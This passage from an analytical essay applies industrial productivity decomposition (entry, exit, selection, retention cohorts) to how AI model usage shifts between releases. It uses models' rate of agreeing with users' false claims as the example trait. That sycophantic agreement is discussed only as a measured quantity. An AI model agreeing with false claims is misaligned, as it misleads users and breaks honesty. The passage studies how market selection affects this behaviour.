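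Some customers move to new versions long before the old ones are shut down. In Ramp's figures for July 2026, Opus 5 received its 3.5% of the month's spending in eight days. If total spending was steady from day to day, it received about 14% of spending during those days. *State of AI* also found that new open-weight models on OpenRouter often reached large-scale use within weeks, and that open models tended to lose share when their developers stopped improving them.

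### Users who stay

Other customers keep using a model after newer ones appear. *State of AI* grouped OpenRouter's users by the month in which they started using a model, then measured how many were still active in each later month. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, after Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5. The figure was about the same for those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. Users who started later left much faster.

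GPT-4o Mini had an even sharper divide. Many users in its first group, from July 2024, stayed, while every later group soon left. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had a loyal group. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, so the number of active users from one group rose again around the third month.

The researchers call this pattern the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella. They suggest that people try each new model on jobs that earlier models couldn't do. When a customer finds the first model that can do their job, they build software around it and then have little reason to switch. Later users have jobs that several models can do, so they switch easily.

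This may be right, but the researchers couldn't read the requests, so they couldn't check whether the loyal users had jobs that no earlier model could do. Later users could also switch to newer rival models soon after they arrived, which might explain why they left even if their work was no different. The retention figures count users, not tokens, so they don't show how much of a model's use comes from loyal users.

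Loyalty of this kind slows selection, because a better model can't quickly win users who have built their software around an old one. It also makes growth depend partly on timing. The first model to do some job can keep its share for months even if later models match it in every respect.

### Counting by the day or by the month

Whether a new model's growth counts as entry or selection depends on how often the analyst measures use. For example, a new model might agree with 5% of false claims in a market where the others average 19%. If its share of use grows from 0.1% on its first day to 20% a month later, and the other models' shares stay the same relative to one another, the market average falls by 2.8 percentage points. An analyst with monthly figures would count the whole fall as entry, while one with daily figures would count only the first day's 0.014 points as entry and the rest as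 selection.

Replacement therefore looks fast and selection slow partly because changes are counted monthly or yearly. A release adds a new type, but the type becomes common only as users move to it from existing models. In daily figures, most of that movement counts as selection. The release is still necessary, since selection couldn't have lowered the average in this way without it. If the question is what a halt to releases would do, it makes more sense to credit the whole fall in the average to the new model.

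### What studies of industry have found

Economists have long used similar calculations to find out why industries become more productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, used census records of American factories from 1977 to 1987. They measured multifactor productivity, which is output relative to the labour, equipment and materials that went into it. In the average industry it rose by about 10% over the decade. They split that growth in two ways:

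| Source of growth | Using shares and productivity at the start | Using averages of start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Change within continuing factories | 48% | 65% |
| Shifts in share among continuing factories | −8% | 10% |
| Factories that changed in both share and productivity | 34% | (included above) |
| Entry and exit | 26% | 25% |

The contribution of shifts among continuing factories is negative by one method and positive by the other, while the contribution of entry and exit is almost the same by both. Entry and exit matter more over long periods. Factories that opened within a given year had about 1% of employment at the end of that year, but those that opened within a given decade had 26% at the end of the decade.

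The effect of replacing factories also depends on how much more productive the new ones are. Factories that opened between 1987 and 1992 produced 12% of output at the end of the period, and those that closed had produced 13% at the start. Together they still accounted for 35% of productivity growth by the first method, because the new factories were about 7% more productive than those that closed, while overall growth was only 3.3%.

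In Slovenia, the choice of method even changes whether entry helped. Labour productivity in manufacturing rose by about 50 log points (a measure similar to percentage points) between 1995 and 2000. New firms added 9.9 points to this growth under Foster and colleagues' first method, but reduced it by 2.3 under Melitz and Polanec's. The results differ because new firms were more productive than the average firm in 1995 but less productive than the older firms still operating in 2000. Melitz and Polanec attribute about 12 points to shifts in share among surviving firms and 8 to the exit of weak ones, so reallocation was important there.

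These figures are a poor guide to the size of selection among AI models. A factory can buy better machines or train its workers, and such changes accounted for most of the growth in both countries. A model with fixed weights can't improve this way. Exact copying would remove the first and third rows of the table, because both require a factory's own productivity to change.

The result also depends on which unit is counted, just as it depends on whether we count labs or model versions. Andersen and Holm note that selection often accounts for a relatively small share of measured productivity growth, and suggest that this is partly because economists count whole firms instead of the separate routines within them.

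Finally, markets usually reward productivity, since a more productive firm can charge less or earn more. But they may not reward or punish an AI model for agreeing with false claims. We therefore can't use Slovenia's 12 points to estimate how strongly selection acts on an AI model's honesty.

### When selection shapes the next models

Selection among today's models can continue to matter after all of them have been replaced, as long as their successors resemble them and keep their users. Suppose the developers of A, B and C replace their models every period, and each new version agrees with false claims one percentage point less often than the last. Users stay with a developer's line or switch as before, so the lines still have growth factors of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5.

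After five periods, A's line agrees with 5% of false claims, B's with 15% and C's with 35%. Each release agreed with a smaller share of false claims than the one it replaced, but the average rate of agreement has still risen from 19% to 24% because C's line now has 55% of use. Selection has had the same effect as in the fixed set, even though all the original models have been replaced.

This example assumes that the gaps between the lines persist. Frank relaxes that assumption by multiplying the covariance by the slope of the successors' trait on their predecessors' trait. If successors preserve only half of the gap between two lines, the slope is 0.5, and the first period of selection contributes 0.009 to the average instead of 0.019. If the successors' behaviour is unrelated to their predecessors', the slope is zero and selection contributes nothing. The objection about rapid replacement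 is right in that last case, but the models being new is not enough to make it right.

Selection can also affect which model lines continue. A company has more reason to keep developing a line that brings in money than to use scarce chips on one that few people use. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's removal, it mentioned how few people still chose the model. Updates also affect selection, since open models on OpenRouter that went without them tended to lose users. Revenue from a popular line can therefore fund the improvements that keep it popular.

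Andersen and Holm suspect something similar in ordinary industries, where selection may have an indirect influence as well as a direct one. Changes within firms appear separate from selection in the accounts, but managers often make them under competitive pressure. For example, if an AI company retrains its model to match a popular rival, the change isn't counted as selection, even though the rival's success prompted it.

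A company can also retrain a model to counteract selection. If C's popularity draws attention to its habit of agreeing with mistakes, its developer might train the next version to disagree more often. In the example above, C's line would have to improve by much more than one point per period to stop the average from rising.

### When the set really is fixed

A halt to training would remove the entry term and leave the selection term, so in the example the average would rise by 0.019 instead of falling by 0.013. The models in use would then be more agreeable than if releases had continued. If the new models had been worse than the old ones, a halt would have prevented the harm of releasing them.

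Open-weight models are close to a fixed set even while training continues elsewhere. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw their copies. Someone who set up such a model two years ago and is satisfied with it may never replace it. Among users like this, the mix of models changes mainly because some people stop using theirs sooner than others.

A model built into a device that never receives updates may last as long as the device, and new releases from AI companies do not change it. For example, suppose two manufacturers each sell a million talking toys and then go out of business. One kind of toy agrees with 30% of children's false claims, and the other agrees with 10%. If families throw away half of the first kind and a tenth of the second, and play with the remaining toys as much as before, the average rate of agreement falls from 20% to about 17%.
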